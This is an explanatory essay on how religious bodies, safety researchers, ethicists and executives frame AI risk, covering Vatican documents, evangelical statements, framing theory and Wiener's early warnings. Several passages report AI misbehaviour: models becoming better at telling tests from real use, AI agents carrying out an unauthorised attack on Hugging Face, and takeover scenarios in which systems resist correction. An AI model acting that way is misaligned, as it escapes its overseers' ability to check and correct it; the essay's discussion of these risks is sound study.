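# Religious and secular framings of AI risk, and who raises the warnings

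## What the warnings about AI say, and how framing is studied

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that the technology is causing serious harm or may do so in the future. Popes, pastors, programmers, company executives and university critics have issued them. These speakers disagree about what the harm would be, what causes it and how to respond. A listener who distrusts churches or technology companies may dismiss a warning from them but take the same warning seriously from someone else.

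### What people fear

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a broad range of dangers from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and AI agents (programs that act on a computer with little supervision). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on the report.

There is solid evidence that criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and that state-linked attackers use it to break into computer systems. The evidence on biological weapons is less settled. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

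Other fears concern the effects of ordinary AI use on jobs and human relations. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment in the evidence published before December 2025, but they did find signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. Economists disagree about what will follow. Bengio and colleagues also reported that AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed more loneliness and less social contact. That pattern alone doesn't show whether the apps make people lonely or lonely people seek out the apps.

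People with quite different politics worry about concentrated power. Semafor reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that autocratic states could use AI for repression. Others worry more about AI companies, and ask whether a handful of firms can hold so much power in a democracy.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this, though models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to detect. Experts differ widely on the odds. Some call loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the findings by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Much of the argument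 concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. If such systems had goals of their own, the people trying to restrain them would be less capable than the systems.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control and extinction are separate claims, though they often appear in the same sentence. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, distinguished them in a November 2026 lecture, partly transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Christiano defined an "AI takeover" as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, so that a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought many deaths were a reasonably likely result but did not include them in the definition, so a person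 could accept the takeover forecast and still doubt that many people would die.

### Who gives the warnings

Religious bodies speak on behalf of a tradition and address its members. The best-known recent statement of this kind is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter on Church teaching. Many clergy and religious scientists also speak about AI on their own behalf.

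The AI safety community is a network of researchers, funders and campaigners who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Much of it grew out of two movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and its donors were major early funders of AI safety work. The rationalists are an online community, centred on the forum LessWrong, that studies reasoning and has discussed AI risk for many years. The AI ethics community focuses instead on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power.

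Relations between the safety and ethics communities have often been bad. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, traced much of the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents they cannot control, whereas ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. A person's view on this affects how urgent the matter looks, where they think money should go, and even whether they think the other side is arguing in good faith. Bristow and colleagues also found that the two agendas differ in values. The safety agenda mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Still, they consider the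 picture of two camps a caricature, since people in both communities want regulation and think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

People also disagree about what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint for AI rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The blueprint treats discrimination and bias in normal use as safety problems, while the bill focuses on mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could pass one standard and fail the other. Wang also cites a November 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, applied the safety community's term "existential" to an individual victim, asking whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner are not existential for the woman they threaten.

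Company leaders warn about technology their own firms build and sell. Amodei is the most prolific of them, and in September 2026 he called for a slowdown in AI development. Academic sceptics doubt that superintelligence is coming, or that losing control of AI is a serious prospect. One of them, the biophysicist David Watts, told the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is a myth based on a materialist worldview (*AI takeover*).

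Watts answered as both a Christian and a scientist, and Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave his lecture. The groups overlap, so listeners can infer less about a speaker from a label than they might expect.

### What a frame is

Researchers who compare such warnings usually speak of frames. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition in *Framing* (1993). A writer or speaker frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them "more salient", meaning easier to notice, find meaning in or remember. The selection promotes one or more of a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, US journalists during the cold war picked out foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other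 side.

The scheme works well on one of the earliest warnings about intelligent machines. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He wrote that anyone who uses one "had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into it is the one they really want.

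The problem Wiener described is a machine that carries out the wrong purpose before anyone can stop it. This happens because the machine runs faster than its owners can think and because they have told it only part of what they want. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His remedy was to get the purpose right before switching the machine on. He also wrote that human understanding of machines should advance as fast as their performance.

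That sentence contains almost no moral judgement. The judgement comes later in the article, where Wiener rejects as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. Entman's definition allows for this, since one sentence may perform several of the four functions and a text need not perform them all.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, also bases an argument on a mismatch of speeds, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature of *The Lord of the Rings*. In Wiener's argument, the machine's operator was too slow, so the two warnings share a cause but point towards different kinds of remedy.

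What a speaker or reporter leaves out also matters. The opening of Christiano's lecture, as Wells quoted it, contains a problem (takeover within three years) and a judgement ("a terrible situation"), but no cause or remedy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported both the forecast and Christiano's remedy, which is for AI laboratories to stop their work on algorithms now.

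Frames can change decisions, at least in the laboratory. Entman's main evidence was an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the certain option as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same option as 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

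That result does not transfer directly to AI, because the experiment changed the wording of a fixed set of outcomes, whereas competing warnings about AI usually describe different outcomes. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences the audience, because people bring their own mental categories to what they read. Someone with strong views on civil liberties, for example, may resist a frame that sways most others. Evidence from analysing texts therefore cannot replace evidence from testing audiences, or vice versa. Entman also criticised researchers who merely count positive and negative statements, since a single prominent image can outweigh many forgettable sentences.

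Scholars of social movements use a related scheme. According to EBSCO's *Framing Theory*, movements identify a problem, propose a solution and give people a reason to join in. Entman's four functions don't include the last element, which matters for campaigns because they need supporters to act as well as agree.

### Religious framings, religious speakers and beliefs likened to religion

Religion comes into arguments about AI in several ways that are easy to confuse.

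A religious framing is a description of AI's dangers that relies on religious concepts, texts or authority, whoever gives it. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, gave one to Evangelicals Now. He said that humans have used technology to seek fame and to find security outside God since the Tower of Babel, which in the Bible people build towards heaven to make a name for themselves. In Entman's terms, the cause is human sin, whereas Wiener's was the speed of machines and the vagueness of instructions. Wilkinson's remedy is to "tread carefully", which plenty of atheists would accept.

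A religious speaker can also give a secular framing, which relies on no religious premise. John Wyatt, a research scientist with the AI Christian Partnership, told the same newspaper that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", but he expected that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. His argument doesn't depend on his faith, and one could test it by looking at what AI agents can do and who has access to them.

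Some observers say that secular beliefs about AI risk resemble a religion. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei complained in a January 2026 essay that AI "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Such a comparison is the critic's claim, which can be right or wrong, and the people it describes need not cite scripture or believe in God. Bristow and colleagues list "pseudo-religious" among the labels that safety researchers regard as insults in place of arguments. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it had been in 2023.

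Some texts are hard to classify as religious or secular. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener described the use of automation for private profit or nuclear war as a sin, which he named "Simony or Sorcery" (simony is the buying and selling of church offices). He called engineers who prize machines for their freedom from human limitations "gadget worshipers". Despite this religious vocabulary, Wiener insisted that his point holds whether or not one believes in God, because anyone with some sense of right and wrong can object to using great powers for base ends. Restating such an argument without the religious words helps classify it. Wiener's argument still holds, so it is secular in its premises and religious mainly in its language, whereas Wilkinson's would lose its account of the cause.

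### A short timeline

- **1960:** Wiener publishes his warning about fast, literal-minded machines in the journal *Science*. He credits the fear that machines might come to rule humanity to an earlier writer, Samuel Butler.
- **1964:** *God and Golem, Inc.* appears. The Marginalian (2019) later judges its concern with machines that make moral decisions to have been far ahead of its time.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and AI policy turns increasingly to safety.
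- **2023:** In March an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In November governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2026:** Pope Leo XIV signs *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 15th, and the Vatican releases it on the 25th.
- **July 2026:** AI agents carry out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.
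- **September 2026:** An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning about superintelligence. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, then puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10% or more, while rating current risks as low, as Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.
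- **November 2026:** Christiano gives his takeover warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer after whom the lectures are named, sounds the alarm at the same event, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

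## The Catholic Church's account of the danger

The Catholic Church bases its warnings about AI on human dignity, the worth every person has regardless of ability or success. It fears that people will use AI in ways that deny this worth, for example by treating workers as costs to cut or patients as sets of data.

### The main documents

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that works on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it alongside the academy. The signatories made a voluntary commitment to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

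A much fuller account followed in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. The Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it, and Pope Francis approved it. They addressed it mainly to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also to anyone who thinks technology should serve people. The Catholic magazine Commonweal pointed out that news coverage had focused on the call for regulation, although much of the note is a reflection on human nature.

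An encyclical carries more authority than a note of this kind, and Leo XIV devoted his first one, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. According to the Vatican, he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Modern Catholic social teaching grew out of that encyclical, so the date places AI in a line of Church teaching about machines, owners and labour. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical* (2026) describes a 42,000-word letter in five chapters on how society can preserve human virtues during rapid technological change. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the launch.

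Leo drew on the Tower of Babel, as Wilkinson did, and on three ideas that also recur in the 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova*: human dignity, the "technocratic paradigm" and the claim that technology is not morally neutral. The note explains the reasoning behind all three in detail.

### Why the Vatican says that AI does not think

The Vatican argues that AI researchers use the word "intelligence" functionally, calling a machine intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. The Turing test is an example, since a machine passes it when a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. In the Vatican's account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes bodily experience, emotion, relationships with others and a moral and religious sense. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks without thinking, and that people should regard it as a product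 of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. In *AI*, an article for the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) put this point first and called the name "artificial intelligence" misleading.

Part of the Church's account is a matter of definition. If thinking requires a living body and an openness to God, then no computer thinks, and no test result could show otherwise. Other parts are open to evidence. For example, the Vatican wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves open the possibility that it could later.

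Neither kind of claim is much evidence of how dangerous AI is. The Vatican observes that people can learn from a sunset or an embrace of reconciliation and that no device can match this, but a program doesn't need such experiences to break into a computer network. But the note also describes AI as able to make certain choices autonomously and to find solutions its programmers did not foresee, which raises questions about human safety.

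The Vatican has a different reason for caring about the definition. It insists that machines do not think largely to defend people who cannot do much. If people equate intelligence with performing tasks, they may begin to value one another by the tasks they can perform. An unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person in pain would then seem worth less.

### The technocratic paradigm

Francis used the term "technocratic paradigm" in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. It refers to the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. The Vatican argues that people who hold this belief often set aside dignity and fraternity for efficiency. The note applies the idea to employment, arguing that if efficiency is the highest aim, human workers are an expense that a sensible manager will reduce.

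In Entman's terms, the Vatican bases its moral judgement on dignity and identifies the technocratic paradigm as the cause. Wiener identified a different cause. A machine that understood its owner perfectly would remove much of the danger he described, but it would not remove the danger the Vatican describes, because an AI system that did exactly what an employer wanted could still time a worker's every movement.

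The Vatican holds that technology is not neutral, though it also calls AI a tool that people can direct to good or bad ends. It argues that a system also carries the outlook of the people who design, own, use and regulate it, and that it can strengthen existing relations of power. On this view, judging an application means looking at its purpose, the means it uses and the view of people built into it. For example, software that ranks patients for treatment by cost contains a judgement about whose treatment is worth paying for, even if the hospital's purpose is to help as many people as it can. The Vatican rejects the use of AI to allocate care predominantly on economic grounds.

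### The argument step by step

The reasoning in *Antiqua et Nova* comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. *Every person has a dignity that does not depend on abilities or economic value.* The Vatican bases this on the belief that God created people in his image. A secular reader can reach it by another route, and the Vatican itself treats human rights as common ground. Some secular philosophers would object, because they base moral worth on capacities such as consciousness, and many of them would not extend it to every unborn child.
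2. *Only people can bear moral responsibility for a decision.* A secular reader can easily accept this about present systems, since nobody can make a chatbot compensate its victims. The Vatican means something stronger. It locates free will in the soul, which rules out machines in principle, and that claim is hard to defend without the theology.
3. *AI systems reflect the values and interests of those who make and control them.* This requires no belief in God. Researchers can check it case by case, for instance by testing a hiring system for bias.
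4. *A few powerful companies control the main AI applications, and the pursuit of efficiency often overrides dignity.* This too is a claim about the world, which an atheist may accept and a Catholic may dispute.

The Church concludes that society should judge each use of AI by whether it respects human dignity, keep people responsible for what AI systems do, and hold companies legally accountable.

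Most of this argument still holds when restated without religious words. The disagreement over the unborn makes little difference to a dispute about monitoring warehouse staff, because both sides agree that the staff matter morally. Other parts of the note depend on faith. The Vatican holds that people must use their abilities for the purpose for which God gave them. It also warns that people who turn to technology in place of relationships with God and one another risk ending up with a "lifeless image", and cites biblical passages about idols. An atheist may share the worry about loneliness but has no reason to call the problem idolatry.

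### What the Vatican wants people to do

The Vatican's first remedy is for human decision-makers to keep ultimate responsibility, with someone accountable at each stage. Deep neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, can reach answers in ways people cannot reconstruct, which makes it hard to decide who is at fault when something goes wrong. The Vatican also asks for laws that hold every company and institution accountable for how it uses AI, with safeguards for transparency and privacy. Users share the responsibility, since they choose to act on a system's output.

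The Vatican accepts that AI may raise productivity and create jobs, but objects that employers often make workers adapt to the speed of machines, which can leave them with fewer skills, more surveillance and duller tasks. It also warns that as AI grows more powerful, human labour could lose its economic value, benefiting a few and impoverishing many. It wants AI to assist human judgement without replacing it, and asks governments to give high priority to job security and just wages. Besides income, the Vatican values work as a way for people to develop, form relationships and take part in society, so generous payments to the unemployed would meet only part of its concern. An economist might argue that earlier machines replaced a great deal of labour and left most people better off, which addresses the concern about income but not the others.

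The Vatican warns that personal data can give whoever holds it power over the individual. It calls surveillance unjustifiable when the aim is to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many, and it wants regulators to watch for this. It also opposes "social scoring", or rating people on their past behaviour and characteristics, because it believes an algorithm should not exclude mercy, forgiveness or the hope that a person can change. Laws that let old criminal convictions lapse reflect a similar idea without the Christian vocabulary.

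Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses these weapons as part of a wider teaching that peace is more than a balance of power between enemies and that force alone cannot secure it.

The note also covers many other subjects. The Vatican warns that children who grow used to chatbots may come to see teachers as mere dispensers of information. It also says that faked images and recordings can erode the trust a society depends on, and that the "cloud" is a misleading name for machines that use large amounts of energy and water.

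### Superintelligence, loss of control and extinction

*Antiqua et Nova* briefly addresses each of these dangers. On superintelligence, the Vatican reports other people's views without adopting any of them or making its own forecast. Some think that a general AI system could one day surpass human intellectual capacities. Others fear that such possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could eclipse the human person, while others welcome the prospect.

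The Vatican itself warns that people could lose control of AI. It says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them, but that as models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". It says this raises the critical question of how to ensure that AI works for people and not against them, but it does not propose a technical answer.

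The Vatican raises the possibility of human extinction in its discussion of war. Some AI researchers fear that machines able to kill autonomously could lead to systems that threaten whole regions or the survival of humanity. The Vatican uses the researchers' term, "existential risk", and says that the danger demands serious attention. The catastrophe it describes would arise from weapons, whereas Christiano's takeover could begin with systems that companies built for ordinary commercial work.

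Of the note's 117 numbered paragraphs, one covers loss of control, one covers existential risk, and part of another covers superintelligence. War as a whole has six paragraphs, the economy and labour seven, and human relationships and education eight each. Inequality has no section of its own but recurs in the passages on society, work and healthcare. Such counts are a crude guide to importance, as Entman warned about counting in general, and a document written for parents and teachers will naturally discuss schools at length. Still, a reader who knew only this note would think of AI mainly as a problem of justice and human relations.

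### Leo's statements since September 2026

Amodei and others called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, but Pope Leo had been talking about a pause long before then, as Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an analysis for the Jesuit magazine *America*. In a more general message that September, Leo urged a conference in Rome to ensure that innovation serves human dignity and the common good, according to the Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*.

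On 30 October, Pope Leo told AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles for AI into practice, the Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). This challenge concerns the main weakness of the Rome Call, which relies on companies and governments to keep their own promises.

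On 2 December Leo asked Nobel Peace Prize winners to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace". Their summit in Rome dealt with nuclear threats, the climate crisis and the risks of AI, according to the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'*.

### Objections and replies

People who worry about loss of control can object that the Vatican underrates autonomous AI. The Vatican says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people assign, which describes Wiener's bottle factory better than a modern model. Developers train modern models on vast amounts of data instead of writing out their rules, and training can produce behaviour that nobody chose. No one had approved the methods of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even if they were pursuing a task someone had given them.

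A defender of the note can reply that the Vatican expected human control to weaken, and that its main demand, that the people who build and release a system answer for what it does, still applies. This reply works well for harms that a court can remedy, but poorly for a harm after which no courts remain. How much this matters depends on how likely such a harm is, which is also what divides the AI safety and AI ethics communities. The Vatican's priorities in 2025 were close to those of the ethics community. Three short passages on losing control are enough if the chance of it is negligible, but far too few if the chance is several per cent.

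Another objection is that if an AI system chose treatments better than doctors did, patients would die because of the rule that doctors should never delegate treatment decisions to AI. The Vatican can answer that it welcomes AI as an aid to diagnosis and that doctors are free to follow a system's advice. But a doctor who always follows the advice has only formal responsibility for the decision, and one who often overrules it may do worse than the system. The Vatican would then have to argue that patients are owed a human decision even if their health is somewhat worse for it. Its emphasis on the relationship between patient and carer suggests that it might argue this.

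Critics of regulation complain instead that the Church sees the dangers of companies more clearly than those of governments. Rules can delay the medical and agricultural tools that the Vatican praises. They can also favour large firms, which can afford lawyers, and so increase the concentration of power that the Vatican deplores. Catholic teaching has a partial answer in subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well. The Vatican applies this principle to AI.

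Subsidiarity allows a higher authority to act where lower ones cannot, so it can accommodate Leo's call for international institutions. A race between AI developers in rival countries is a plausible case, since a state can slow only its own companies. It is much less certain that rival states would accept such an authority, and some Christians, including the investor Peter Thiel, oppose the idea on theological grounds.

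## Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist accounts

Nobody can speak for all Protestants, Jews, Muslims or Buddhists as the pope speaks for the Catholic Church. Writers in these traditions draw on old ideas about God, human beings and the things people make, but they disagree about what those ideas imply for AI. Christians have used the same doctrine to argue for restraining AI, for adopting it and for not worrying about it.

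### The image of God

In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in his image and gives them dominion over the other living creatures. Jews and Christians take this to mean that every person has special worth, and many add that God holds people responsible for the rest of creation.

American evangelicals, Protestants who emphasize personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, applied the idea to AI early. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The commission described it in *Nine months later* as the first set of principles on emerging technology from a Protestant group. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, including the convention's president, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).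 The commission later reprinted its twelve articles in *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches.

The signatories denied that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God entrusted to humanity alone. They concluded from this that people may not hand their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created", that a human must oversee or review any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and that nobody should delegate governing authority to AI, however advanced it becomes.

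These rules limit what people may give away, so they are less help against a system that takes power without permission, as in Christiano's account of a takeover. The signatories expected future AI to "far surpass many human abilities", but they did not discuss what to do if such a system resisted correction. They did say that nothing people create can supplant humanity as God's image bearers. That assurance is about status, and it could hold even after a takeover, because people who had lost control of their affairs would still bear God's image.

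Early critics had other complaints. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was strong on theology but weaker on practical issues. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon and had reviewed the text before publication, found it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. An evangelical AI scientist welcomed religious leaders' interest in the subject but called the document disappointing in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019).

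Parker's complaint matters for policy because Protestants traditionally teach that sin distorts everything people do, and anyone who believes this has reason to distrust developers who promise to regulate themselves. The Southern Baptists moved partway toward this view in 2023. In a resolution at their annual meeting, they mentioned the Fall, humanity's original turn away from God, and asked civic, industry and government leaders to regulate AI with the utmost care.

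Their most recent text, Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), has a narrower purpose. Southern Baptist leaders, including the heads of their seminaries, published it in June 2026. The statement uses the image of God to explain why pastors should not let a machine replace their own study, counselling or mentoring. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. Because it is advice for ministers, the omission doesn't show that its signatories think the danger is small, but the statement doesn't help pastors answer a warning like Christiano's.

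Others have used the doctrine to address control. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, thinks many people dislike AI because it represents a loss of control over the dominion that God gave to humanity and not to robots, according to The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026). That same week, the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright urged Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility, according to the same outlet's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026).

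The belief that God made people in his image can also be a reason to build AI. In October 2025 Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome signed a statement that AI must remain under human control. They based it on the belief that God formed all people in his likeness, but they listed a "capacity to co-create with the Divine" among the gifts this brings, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The evangelicals of 2019 likewise called the development of AI a demonstration of human creative ability.

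The doctrine therefore supports both invention and human control, which are compatible as long as people can control what they invent. It would support a halt only if nobody could build very advanced AI without giving up dominion. Whether anyone could is a technical question that readers can't settle from Genesis.

### Idolatry

Idolatry is giving a created thing the worship or ultimate trust that belongs to God. The biblical writers especially scorned statues, because people were bowing to things they had made themselves. According to Psalm 115, idols have mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see, and those who trust in them become like them.

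*Image and Artifact*, an evangelical statement of 2026 with 24 articles, carefully applies the psalm to AI. Its drafters point out that machines, unlike statues, now do seem to speak, see and answer, which makes them more tempting to trust. They think people may treat a machine as a god, but not that it could become one. Theologia et Vita's *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), which introduced the statement, complained that evangelicals had so far responded to AI with alarm or enthusiasm but little good theology.

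Other Christians share this worry. The blogger religionprof (2026), in *Religion And Rogue AI*, is less concerned that AI will rebel than that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine". Vic Gundotra, a former Google executive who became a Catholic, said the prospect of AI becoming an idol keeps him up at night, according to The Christian Post's *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol* (2026).

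Idolatry requires no advance in technology, because people can depend on even an unreliable chatbot with no goals of its own for purpose or comfort in place of God. It is a separate problem from loss of control, since a superintelligent system that everyone distrusted would not be an idol even if it were about to kill them. Idolatry can still contribute to loss of control, because people who trust a system completely are unlikely to check what it is doing.

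In *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, Colton Bernasol, a columnist for The Christian Century, a magazine of the more liberal "mainline" Protestant churches, argues that society is being asked to sacrifice its workers and the environment to a misplaced faith. Bernasol recalls a seminary lecture during which the speaker's chatbot began listening to its own voice and malfunctioned. An audience member defended the technology by saying that with AI everybody can become a manager, and Bernasol heard in this a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism. Someone who doesn't believe in God could make the same complaint about workers.

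If the fault lies with people who worship AI rather than with AI itself, they can stop worshipping it and still use it. The Dallas Express' *When AI promises salvation Christians should pay attention* argues that technology is not inherently evil, but that looking to it for salvation, security or ultimate hope is idolatry. *Image and Artifact* also rejects wholesale withdrawal from AI.

The Bible contains a harsher precedent. In the Second Book of Kings, King Hezekiah destroys a bronze serpent because the Israelites had begun to burn incense to it, even though Moses had made it at God's command and it had once healed people. A Christian who wanted to ban AI companions could cite this story and argue that too many users can't treat them as mere tools.

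The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, is more suspicious still. According to Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, he thinks that technologies people treat as neutral may be spiritual weapons, and he regards AI as an "invocation" rather than an invention. On that view, using AI in moderation would be no safer than using a Ouija board in moderation. The claim is hard to assess. Developers do not fully understand their systems, but that would also be expected if the systems were merely complicated.

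### Human overreach

Many Christians fear that people are reaching for powers or a status that belong to God. Their usual example is the Tower of Babel, which also appears in the pope's encyclical. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who calls himself an "AI ethics translator", told Evangelicals Now that the story shows a "comparable human overreach" to what is happening with AI. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel says AI has revived an ancient urge "to play God", according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*.

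Preachers can easily find quotations to support this. Christianity Today's *Will AI Make Us Like Gods?*, a resource for sermons, quotes SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son as saying that artificial superintelligence would evolve into "Super Wisdom" and contribute to the happiness of all humanity. It also cites a prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that advanced AI will cure all diseases.

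The second example shows a weakness in the charge of overreach. Doctors also cure diseases, and the evangelicals of 2019 described medical advances from AI as expressions of God's grace. A critic who calls a project overreach has to say which limit it crosses. *Image and Artifact* is more precise than most texts on this point. It accepts useful machines but condemns the hope of gaining immortality by uploading minds, merging with machines or engineering a "singularity" (a sudden, transforming leap in technology). It calls such hopes "a tower of Babel raised in silicon", because God has promised eternal life through the resurrection of the dead.

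That objection is to what people hope to gain from AI, so it would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. It has little bearing on a company that wants to sell an office assistant and accidentally loses control of it.

Christian writers draw different lessons from Babel about how impressive AI is. In Genesis 11:5, God comes down to see the tower. Spencer (2025), in *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, takes this as a sign of how small the tower was beside God, and concludes that Christians should not be in awe of superintelligence. Spencer also doubted that the technology was within reach. Progress since then has weakened that doubt, but the theological point does not depend on it. In the next verse, God says that nothing the builders propose will now be beyond them. Steven Britt, a mathematician and minister, quotes that line in United Church of God's *The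 Rise of AI* as a grave warning about human ingenuity.

The story of Babel ends when God confuses the builders' language and they abandon the city. A campaigner could use it to argue that some projects should stop, and an optimist could reply that God will stop them if necessary. The Christian thinkers interviewed by Evangelicals Now, two of whom brought up Babel, agreed that simply rejecting AI is not the answer.

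### End-times prophecy

Some Christians believe that the Bible describes the last period of history in enough detail for people to recognise it. They rely mainly on the Book of Revelation, in which a beast deceives the world and nobody can buy or sell without its mark. Many connect the beast with the Antichrist, a final enemy of Christ.

In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on a sermon of this kind by Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He started from Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Questions from the congregation had prompted the sermon, according to Higgins in *AI Has a God Problem* (2026). Hutchinson said he had never heard as much anxiety about anything in about 50 years of preaching, including wars and the economy.

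Unlike most Christians who call AI an idol, Hutchinson described the machine itself as ambitious. His view is closer to that of safety researchers who fear systems with goals of their own, though he was interpreting a prophecy and they would want experimental evidence.

Hutchinson also told Higgins that when people hear others "projecting doom and despair", they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. Such despair is weak evidence for the prophecy, because a powerful and poorly understood technology would make people anxious, as nuclear weapons did, whether or not Revelation had foretold it. Nor is the prophecy good evidence that AI is dangerous, since a sermon about Revelation gives a listener no new information about what AI systems can do.

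John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian writer, develops the prophetic reading in his book *God, AI and the End of History*. According to the publisher's description, Lennox warns that AI could deceive billions of people, as he believes Revelation foretells. Muehlenberg (2025), in *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things*, quotes passages from the book in which Lennox argues that deepfakes make it possible to deceive a population almost without limit, and that the most terrifying prospect may be control of the world by "a single human despot". Lennox sees early signs of this in the surveillance states of North Korea and China.

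Because the despot is human, different policies seem relevant. The Dallas Express similarly describes the Antichrist as a person who might use a superintelligent system as a tool. Readers who accept this view have grounds to oppose mass surveillance and digital systems that could exclude people from trade. Secular critics of concentrated power want much the same, and neither group has to believe that AI could escape its owners.

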